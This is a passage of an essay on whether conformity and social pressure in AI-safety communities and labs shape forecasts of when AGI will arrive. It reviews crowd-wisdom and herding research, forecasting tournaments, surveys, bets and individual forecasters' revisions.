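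A group's accuracy also depends on whose answers its members see. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran an online experiment with 1,360 people. In some groups, every member saw the answers of the same number of neighbours, while in others everyone saw the answer of one central person. The averages of the evenly connected groups became more accurate, because people with better first guesses changed them less and so influenced the others more than the others influenced them. In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the central person's guess, which made it more accurate if that guess was on the same side of the average as the true answer and less accurate otherwise.

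Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether a central figure helps depends on how the first guesses are distributed as well as on the shape of the network. If the crowd's average is already far from the truth, there is less accuracy to lose by giving one person extra weight.

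AI-safety communities look more like the centralised groups. Many people read the same few forecasts, such as Cotra's report in 2020 and *AI 2027* in 2025, and few forecasters read thousands of replies with equal care. So the accuracy of the community's timeline probably depends heavily on those few forecasts. The experiment doesn't show whether they are too early or too late, and Cotra's date was far later than Kokotajlo's.

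All these guesses had answers that the experimenters could look up. One study closer to forecasting, *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, had 2,037 people predict the prices of shares, oil and gold. Learning from others improved accuracy in a round held during the turmoil of the Brexit vote. That is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters in a period of surprises, although price predictions can be checked within weeks, much sooner than most AI timelines.

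### Young analysts and famous economists

Unlike students in a laboratory, professional forecasters have careers to protect. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000), in *Security analysts' career concerns and herding of earnings forecasts*, followed thousands of US stock analysts through the 1980s and 1990s. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when the researchers compared equally accurate analysts. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus and revised their forecasts more often than experienced analysts did, apparently because they had noticed these risks.

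Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing the penalty that people in AI describe. It includes a record of who left, which the testimony from labs lacks. Young lab researchers, like young analysts, have little reputation to fall back on. But forecasting is an analyst's job, and her employer compares her forecasts with reported earnings every few months. Most lab employees write code or run experiments, so their managers have less reason to care what year they give for AGI.

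Economists disagree about whether analysts in general herd. Michael Clement and Senyo Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that moved towards the consensus, which suggests that timid analysts were withholding useful information. In *Who Herds?*, Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006) checked whether actual earnings fell above or below each forecast, and concluded that analysts move further from the consensus than their evidence justifies. Young analysts may still be timid even if the profession as a whole exaggerates its differences from the consensus, as you would expect if standing out gets analysts noticed once they can survive a mistake.

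In *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters*, Owen Lamont (2002) studied the forecasts of the US economy that *Business Week* collected each year. He found that economists' forecasts became more extreme and less accurate as the economists became older and better established. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) studied another set of economic forecasts and found that independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus.

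If these habits carry over to AI, a junior employee's timeline should stay near her lab's consensus, and the most extreme dates should come from people with an established reputation, a following or a company of their own. Those dates could be early or late. Amodei's very early date and Erdil's late one both came from founders. Lamont's result is also a reason not to treat willingness to depart from the consensus as a sign of accuracy. The senior economists he studied faced less pressure than their juniors, and the forecasts they made with that freedom were worse.

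### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

A committee of the US Federal Reserve sets interest rates at closed meetings. For years the staff taped these meetings to prepare the minutes and kept transcripts, though most members believed that the tapes were erased afterward. When this became public in 1993, the committee agreed, under pressure from Congress, to publish the transcripts after five years. The same people therefore debated the same kind of question first believing that their words were private and later knowing that they would be published.

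Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, compared the two periods and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan, once they knew that the public would read their words. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to analyse what members talked about, and compared newcomers with veterans on the assumption that newcomers had more reputation to win or lose. After the change, newcomers brought more figures and covered more topics when the committee discussed the state of the economy, but joined less in the back-and-forth when it debated what to do. The researchers judged that the better preparation outweighed the reduced participation, since newcomers' remarks had more influence on the discussion than before.

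Comparing a lab to the Federal Reserve is fair because a lab has a chief executive with a known view and staff who talk both on internal channels and in public. The comparison suggests that people who expect AGI late would disagree with the chief executive more freely in a meeting than on a podcast. It also suggests that publicity can help, because forecasters may work harder on their reasons when they know strangers will read them. However, the Federal Reserve's members were choosing a policy together, which gave them reasons to look united that members of a forum don't have.

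### Months of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 for 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone, then in teams within their own group, and then with members of the other group. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes prizes for accurate forecasts and for rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

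*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months, although the organisers had hoped they would converge. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Fatigue may explain part of the lack of movement, because about half of the experts dropped out and some participants later said they had little energy left by the time the two groups met.

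The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, which had fewer people and gave them more support. It recruited 11 sceptics, 9 of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two had to summarise each other's views, which they learned to do well. But the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%.

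Even that small movement had little to do with the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4. One mentioned a shift in the "[O]verton window", the range of opinions people consider respectable. He was treating how comfortable other people felt with the subject as evidence about the danger, which is sensible if public concern leads to better laws.

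These results count against the simplest idea of conformity, that people drift towards the views of whoever is in the room. However, each participant had ten allies, and Asch's subjects needed only one to resist the majority. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed and invited sceptics because they argued well, so they had selected people who were hard to persuade. Participants in such projects often fail to convert their opponents anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects and found that only about 34% reported a change of belief, while 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

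### Did each camp conform to itself?

The collaboration also found some evidence that people trust their own side most. The organisers asked participants how various events before 2030 would change their forecasts. For each camp, the most informative event was its own peers changing their minds. If the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would be 1%, compared with 0.02% otherwise. If three of five named safety researchers said that their estimate of the risk had halved, the median concerned participant's estimate would be 6%, compared with about 32% otherwise. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.10% whether or not the safety researchers said this.

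Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations, using a distinction that Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955. People may go along with their peers to be accepted (normative influence) or because they treat their peers' opinions as evidence (informational influence). Rosenberg and colleagues think informational influence is more likely here, because when someone whose reasoning you trust changes her mind, she has presumably learned something.

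The sceptics and the concerned participants both seem to have imagined what news could have changed their peers' minds and then responded to that news in their own way. A sceptic who wanted above all to fit in would follow the other superforecasters to 5%, but the median sceptic would go only to 1%. A concerned participant who merely copied the safety researchers would halve her 25% forecast, but the median one would cut it by three quarters. Forecasts also varied widely within each camp, with the concerned participants starting anywhere from 4% to 65% and the sceptics ranging from 3% down to one in a billion. To the median participant, even these top-ranked questions were worth only 1 or 2% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

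Still, a person who updates only on the opinions of her own side can reach the same forecasts as someone who is afraid to disagree with them. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that after so much time on LessWrong he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype. He had stopped meeting such people, though nobody had pressured him.

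One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the two camps had unequal reasons to resist changing their estimates. If AI-safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This would make the concerned camp more likely to fool itself. But superforecasters have a reputation for calm to protect, and several of the concerned participants did lower their estimates.

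The two camps were arguing about catastrophe rather than when AGI will arrive. They gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The project therefore can't show how either camp's date for AGI would respond to pressure.

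### What made people more independent

Writing down an answer before hearing the group's reduces conformity, even if nobody else will read it. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment and had some subjects do this. Those subjects gave in far less often than the others, even when they knew they would throw the paper away. Ord's 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute was an informal version. A lab or a reading group could copy it in ten minutes, but it works properly only once. If a researcher has spent three years hearing "2029", the group will already have influenced the estimate she writes in private.

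Anonymity removes the penalty for standing out but not the influence of other people's opinions. Subjects in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment who answered anonymously conformed less than those who sat face to face, but they still conformed. Privacy can also reduce preparation, as it did among newcomers at the Federal Reserve, who prepared less when they thought nobody outside would read what they said. One compromise would be to collect forecasts anonymously but require forecasters to give their reasons.

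Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In the Swiss replication of Asch's experiment, paying for correct answers lowered the error rate from 33% to 25%, which left most of the effect intact. When the answer isn't obvious, payment can make the group less accurate. In the experiment behind *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, people who earned money for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average, because that was a good way to be accurate, and the group lost the variety that had made its average useful. When people earned money for the group's accuracy instead, their answers stayed more varied and the group did better. A forecasting contest that pays the best individual could therefore lead many people in a lab to give the same timeline.

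Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and that may encourage bold ones. In the 2022 tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when a possible embarrassing score is further off. Asking a forecaster who predicts AGI in 2029 what AI will be able to do by next summer brings that possible score closer.

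A visible dissenter had the largest effect, cutting conformity in Asch's experiment from 32% to 5%. Subjects became much more willing to say what they saw even when the dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's. A colleague who insists that AGI is a century away may therefore make it easier for someone else to say 2045, even if the colleague is wrong. But the protection could be temporary. In one variation, the dissenter joined the majority halfway through, and subjects soon conformed about as often as if they had never had an ally.

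## Surveys of who expects what, and whom they follow

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Respondents could also name themselves if they relied on their "inside view", meaning the view they reached through their own reasoning before giving any weight to other people's opinions.

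### Whom the forums followed

The respondent's own inside view and Ajeya Cotra were each at least twice as common as any other answer. Next came Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. The order changed only a little when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

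The organisers also grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 report in one cluster, named after Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a cluster of his own. So three of the five people respondents named most often counted as roughly one source. This supports Clarke's suspicion that listeners were double counting a few people's forecasts.

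But the people at the top of the list disagreed about dates. One respondent later recalled being strongly influenced by two forecasts, Cotra's of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years. In 2022, Cotra's dates were at least 18 years away, so people who deferred to Cotra, the community's favourite source, were not adopting a short timeline.

The same respondent thought they had probably written "inside view" on the form, but no longer believed they had had one. Instead, they had been confused, had disagreed with some of other people's methods, and had picked up intuitions by spending time with a group. Nobody had pressed them to agree, and until they saw the results they hadn't realised how many people around them were deferring to the same few forecasters. A commenter suspected that others had also exaggerated their independence, because "it's cool to say you have inside views".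 Anonymity would not fully prevent this, since people may not like to admit, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own.

The organisers warned that the 91 respondents were probably not typical even of forum users, since anyone could answer. They also noted that respondents ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one. Someone who relied 90% on herself and 10% on Cotra would have given the same first two answers as someone who split her trust almost evenly. Finally, they had not specified how much work a person must do on an argument before its conclusion counts as her own.

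### Inside views and second thoughts

In 2021, Kokotajlo told Ngo that cascades had made the community's timelines longer, and cited a poll as part of his evidence. He had asked readers of his post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* for their inside views and for their all-things-considered views, which also take other people's opinions into account. He reported that the inside views implied notably shorter timelines.

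Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The poll asked how likely it was that someone would then have built transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, by the end of 2020. He meant this as a way to ask whether 10³⁵ calculations would be enough to train such an AI with the ideas of 2020, and the poll did not ask for a date. Cotra's report implied a probability of about 50%. Kokotajlo's inside view was 99%, which he lowered to 90% to allow for other people's judgment and for possibilities he hadn't thought of. The responses suggested to him that hardly anyone would answer below 80%, but he then talked to a few people who did, and lowered his own answer to 80%.

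By his estimate, someone who moved from 50% to 80% on this question should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. Some of the people he talked to said that 80% or more seemed right, but that they would lower it to 50% because such things usually turn out harder than they look, which would delay their forecasts by about a decade. Kokotajlo refused to make the same correction because he thought the fear of sounding like a crank was probably the stronger bias.

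The poll is weaker evidence of a cascade than it first appears. A reader who lowers her probability in case she has missed something would do so even if she had never heard anyone else's forecast. Kokotajlo printed his own figures of 99% and 90% just above the poll, so anyone reading the post in order saw, before answering, a gap like the one he later reported. The respondents had also chosen to read a long argument for short timelines.

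If deference explains the gap, it would also shorten forecasts at a company whose chief executive expects AGI within three years. Anyone repeating the poll at a lab would therefore need to ask respondents for both views and ask whose opinions account for the difference.

The gap was far larger among people outside the community. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament with results from Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need and when someone could afford it. Asked directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. The model gave 53% when it used the superforecasters' estimates as inputs and 65% when it used the experts'. The forecasters may have doubted that computing power was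 the main obstacle, which would be a good reason to reject the model. They may also never have put their separate estimates together, or 53% may have seemed an absurd thing to say in 2022. The figures fit all three explanations, and the last would be social pressure towards long timelines.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to avoid deference by asking AI-safety researchers, interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, to answer only from their own model of the world, as far as they could. Many expected the first human-level AI to be a larger version of models like GPT-4 with some new tweaks, while a smaller number thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. Asking people not to defer probably helps with opinions they know they took from others, but it can't do much about opinions whose source they have forgotten.

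### What people think their colleagues think

People can conform to a norm that hardly anybody believes in. A survey can detect this by asking people for both their own opinion and their guess at the average opinion.

AE Studio, a software company that also does research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds the effective altruists, for about 375 people in all. The alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years, that is, by 2029.

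This result is evidence against the belief that AI-safety researchers all expect AGI at any moment. A member of this group who expected it in 2035 would have agreed with most of her colleagues about the next five years. But the question doesn't show how they would have received her if she had said 2050, because "no" is the answer both of someone who gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving within five years and a 70% chance within eight, and of someone who thinks it is a century away.

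Respondents most clearly misjudged which causes effective altruists care about. One of the survey's organisers wrote in a forum reply that people had expected the community to be keener on longtermist causes, those aimed at protecting the distant future, than its members' own answers showed. The organiser added that almost all the respondents were highly engaged effective altruists, so they misjudged the movement despite being familiar with it.

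Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, made a similar mistake on a subject closer to timelines. In a 2022 survey, only 17% of them agreed that bigger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, far fewer than respondents had predicted.

In both cases people overestimated support for the view that gets the most attention. The most likely reason is that people who think that scaling up will solve everything, or that the far future matters most, have more to say about it than people who don't. If timelines work the same way, a researcher who hears all week about AGI arriving in 2028 will guess that her colleagues expect it sooner than they do. The AE Studio results on causes don't settle whether she would then change what she says.

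### How far apart the groups are

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of people who build AI. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters about AGI. The table compares these answers with those of the alignment researchers and the participants in the 2022 tournament.

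| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 machine-learning researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
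| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | After the tournament | Transformative AI by 2070 | 16% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | After the tournament | Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% |
| About 125 alignment researchers | Spring 2024 | AGI within five years | Generally no |

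The 2026 medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and half of that 80% lies before 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and the expert's overall median is some years later.

A lab researcher who expects AGI in 2050 expects it slightly sooner than the median expert on the institute's panel. If she feels eccentric at work, the reason must be her workplace, because her view is ordinary outside it. The superforecasters' median is also slightly earlier than the experts', though superforecasters as a group have no lab shares to protect and little reason to care what people in Berkeley think of their views.

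None of the rows is specifically about lab staff. Some of the 2,778 respondents worked in industry, and a few presumably at frontier labs, but their views can't be inferred from a median for the whole group. The forecasts also come from different years, and a year makes a large difference in this field. Slow publication can make forecasts even more dated. AI Impacts ran another survey round in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, when the forecasts were already 21 months old.

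### Same people, different question

The researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than they could do every task. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap surprised even the people who ran the survey. If one team had asked lab staff about tasks and another had asked professors about occupations, the gap would have looked like a huge cultural difference between the two groups.

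Journalists and campaigners can take very different headlines from the same survey. TIME (2024) reported the researchers' 10% chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task by 2027, but reporting the survey's 2116 date would have been equally accurate. The researchers also disagreed with each other. According to one reanalysis, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. An employee whose colleagues expect AGI soon could find many machine-learning researchers who share that view and many who think it is ridiculous.

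The Forecasting Research Institute drew complaints in 2025 over how it framed a survey question. It had asked its panel whether a slow, moderate or rapid scenario would best fit AI at the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and compose a three-minute song as good as a major record label's. Robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that this was already AGI or close to it, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors answered that respondents only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". Some panellists had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true.

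The author's answer is reasonable but incomplete. Respondents who know little about the subject may choose the middle option because it seems sensible, and here that option was well beyond the AI of 2025.

The critic had a better objection to how the institute reported the results. The institute had originally written that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of AI progress so obviously fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress, in which case nobody will. She might answer 51%, the average of the two outcomes, or 100%, the more likely outcome. Someone who is certain that the panel will split evenly between rapid and moderate would answer 50%, although she has no doubt about what AI will be like.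 In December 2025 the institute rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Such details can make a group look more or less bullish than it is. A lab employee who read that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance might have thought outsiders were starting to agree with her company, and a colleague with a long timeline might have felt more alone.

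Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. The report's author thought this showed a problem with measuring tiny probabilities and didn't cast doubt on other questions. That may be right, but timelines also have low-probability tails, and claims about AGI arriving in two years or in eighty depend on them.

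### Who answers, who joins and who has seen what

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. A critic pointed out that leading medical journals usually want a response rate of at least 60%, and suspected that people who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. The organisers had not told invitees that the survey was about risk. They had tried offering $100 the year before, but found that if anything it discouraged people from taking part.

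A defender of the survey calculated how much uneven response rates could distort its results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be only about 18%. But the largest difference in response rates the organisers found between groups, such as academics and people in industry, was a factor of about 1.5, which would make the true share about 31%. The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose half the respondents expect AGI by 2047, and people who expect it early are 1.5 times as likely to answer. Then 40% of everyone invited expects it by that year, and the true median is later. Such a bias could move a median by several years, but it probably wouldn't move it from 2047 to 2030.

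Who enters a profession can have a larger effect than who answers a survey. In another survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire power and avoid being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Perhaps the arguments persuade most people who hear them, or perhaps people who are already worried seek them out. Either could also explain cases where alignment researchers expect AGI sooner than professors do.

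Lab staff may also have seen models that the public hasn't, which is a good reason for them to have shorter timelines, but probably not much shorter. Staff who use a model six months before its release are only six months ahead of everyone else, which can't explain a 15-year difference in medians unless what they saw changed their minds about the whole trend. In that case, outsiders should move most of the way towards the insiders' view once the model is released. If the gap stays as wide after several releases, early access is not the main cause.

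Definitions, non-response, selection and early access could each widen a gap between two groups' forecasts even if nobody felt pressure to agree. Pressure could also exist without a gap, if both groups were hiding the same doubts.

### Would they bet on it?

Some sceptics have offered bets to test what people believe about AI timelines. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that superintelligent AI would not exist by the end of 2028. If the user won, the other person would pay in January 2029. The user wrote to several prominent people who worried about AI, found no one to take the bet, and concluded that the most likely explanation was that people "do not actually believe in short AI timelines".

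A simpler explanation is the risk of not being paid. Suppose someone really thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligent AI by the end of 2028, but only an 80% chance that anyone will be around and willing to pay her if it comes. On an even $10,000 bet, she expects to gain 0.5 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $4,000, and to lose 0.5 × $10,000, or $5,000, so she should refuse. To break even, she would need a date by which she thinks superintelligence has about a 56% chance of arriving, or about 67% if she thinks the chance of payment is only 50%.

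Another user made roughly this point and suggested that the sceptic pay up front and get the money back with a profit if the world was still going in 2029. The sceptic had already made a similar bet. Such a bet is better evidence of sincerity, but only for the person who makes it. It also can't reveal hidden long timelines, because an employee afraid to say "2045" at work will not want her name on a public bet against her employer's forecast.

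### The study that would help most

To separate social pressure from the other explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign lab staff to answer either anonymously or by name, which none of these surveys did. Everyone would get the same definition of AGI and give the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Random assignment would make the two groups similar, on average, in their access to unreleased models, their reasons for joining the company and their beliefs. If those who answered by name gave earlier dates, the most likely reason would be that other people might see how they had answered.

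The study would need hundreds of participants. Suppose 20% of the staff who answer anonymously give a median after 2040, but only 10% of those who answer by name report one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. If the true figures were 10% and 5%, they would need about 430 in each. A frontier lab with several thousand employees could supply that many, but researchers would have to combine many safety non-profits of 30 people.

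Employees also have to believe that the survey is anonymous. In a team of eight, an employee's job title and years of service may be enough to identify her, so an outside organisation should collect the answers and ask for few personal details. Researchers could protect people further by having each employee flip a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she says truthfully whether her median is after 2040. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" reflects the employee's view or the coin. But if 60% of all employees answer "yes", about 50 of those 60 points come from heads, and the other 10 come from the half who flipped tails, so about 20% of staff have a median after 2040. At these figures, researchers would need six times as many people to match the precision of a direct question.

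Researchers should also ask respondents what they think would happen to a colleague who publicly predicted AGI in 2045, and to one who predicted it in 2029. Asking about both is important because staff may expect trouble for giving any date in public. To check whether these fears are justified, the researchers could show employees a short memo by an imaginary colleague, with half the copies predicting 2029, half predicting 2045, and the rest of the text identical. Readers would rate the colleague's judgment and say whether they would want her on their team. Comparing the two groups' answers would measure the penalty without asking anyone to admit to imposing one.

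People with the most to hide may refuse to take part, especially once they learn that they must give their names. Researchers should therefore assign people to the two groups only after they have agreed to join, and count how many drop out of each. Many more dropouts in the named group would suggest that people were nervous, although some would just dislike having their names in a database.

To learn whether working at a lab changes people's AI timelines, researchers would have to survey recruits before their first day and again each year. They could compare the recruits with people who turned down an offer from the same lab and took a job elsewhere, since both groups would have passed the same interviews. If the groups began with similar median timelines and only the recruits' median shortened by several years, something at work would have caused the change. It might be time spent with colleagues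 or access to unreleased models, and researchers would have to ask which in the yearly survey.

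## How forecasts moved and how they scored

If social pressure favours early dates, insiders should shorten their timelines more readily than they lengthen them, since only lengthening would hurt their standing among colleagues. Their short-range predictions should also have overestimated the pace of progress more often than outsiders' did. Since 2025 a few prominent forecasters have published their changes of mind, and enough predictions have come due to attempt a test of both patterns.

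### Standing still takes good news

A forecaster should move her median date for AGI later as years pass without it, even if she learns nothing else. The forecaster in the earlier example gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2050. If 2029 ends without AGI, her new median is the date by which she originally gave it a 62.5% chance, because that date splits the remaining 75 percentage points in half. If her probability rises evenly between 2034 and 2050, that date is the end of 2042, eight years later than her original median.

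A median forecast that stays at the same year for a long time needs explaining, because the expected wait keeps getting shorter. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a history of forecasts by Kokotajlo, who founded the organisation, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with him. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the wait he expected fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came out in that period and may have justified the shorter wait, but a forecaster who disliked lengthening his timeline would have left the same record.

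### Two forecasters, out and back

Kokotajlo's timelines shortened mostly before he joined a lab. His median was around 2070 in 2018, around 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The first two dates are rough conversions from the probability he gave for 2040, and the third is for a "point of no return" that might come before AGI, so the drop may look steeper than it was. He joined OpenAI in 2022, and by December of that year his median had moved from 2029 to 2027. Working there can explain at most about two years of the 43-year shift from 2070 to 2027, although friends in AI safety could have influenced him earlier.

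From 2025 he moved his median later, to 2028 in February, the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 by the following January. He gave reasons each time, including an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and progress that was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's median was 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 when the scenario came out. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the team's model and news that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and to the start of 2035 by January 2026.

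We can compare Lifland and Kokotajlo with a larger group that saw the same evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for "strong AGI" moved back 28 months over the same year, from July 2031 to November 2033 (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). Lifland lengthened his forecast by about 30 months and Kokotajlo by about 41, if his "2027" meant the middle of the year. Metaculus users are hardly a random sample of outsiders, and they were answering a different question, but neither man looks reluctant to lengthen his forecast compared with them.

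Both men then reversed direction, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. The length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had thought. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the task length needed to automate coding from three years of human work to one.

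Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline by about two and a half years over nine months, then shortened it by a year and a half in three months. He shortened it nearly twice as fast as he had lengthened it, which is what social pressure would predict. Lifland, however, lengthened his by four years in seven months, slightly faster than he later shortened it. This comparison covers only two people and one swing each way, so the difference in pace may only reflect how much news arrived in each period.

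### Moved by company

In mid-2024, Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035, which he attributed at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". The other testimony contains no such admission. Lifland wrote that he had forgotten the exact reason, and he didn't say that anyone had pressed him. He may simply have heard good arguments. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he had guarded against this influence by generally assuming that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for having them.

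Working on *AI 2027* also seems to have brought the two men's forecasts closer. Their medians were 11 years apart when the first draft began in January 2024 and three years apart by publication in April 2025, mainly because Lifland's moved seven years earlier. He attributes much of his change to other causes, such as AI's scores on research tasks and an early version of the team's model that gave shorter timelines than he expected.

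After that the forecasts stopped converging. In August 2026 a reader of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that their predictions had not moved closer together even as Kokotajlo's date approached. A team member replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst" and that the team should discuss it more. Another reader preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views "without pressure to conform". If conformity were strong in the team, two colleagues who share a model and a website would be unlikely to disagree by several years for this long.

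The forecasters defer both to people with shorter timelines and to people with longer ones. In April 2026 they gave a little weight to the views of lab researchers they respected, who expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the forecasters did. These researchers said the same in public and in private, which is some evidence that they don't exaggerate for an audience. That evidence is weaker because a private conversation with a well-known forecaster isn't anonymous.

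In August, Kokotajlo's forecast was longer than it would have been if he had not deferred to others. He was forecasting when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a lab would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. He thought AI already doubled programmers' speed and that the milestone corresponded to a twentyfold increase. Subtracting one from each multiplier to isolate AI's contribution, he needed growth from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested that this contribution doubled about every three and a half months, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety non-profit, sensed that growth was slower.

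In this simple version of the calculation, 4.2 doublings take about 15 months at the faster rate, ending in November 2027, and about 21 months at the slower rate, ending in May 2028. Listening to colleagues he respected moved Kokotajlo's forecast six months later, toward the longer timelines that are supposedly unfashionable.

### The mood swung both ways

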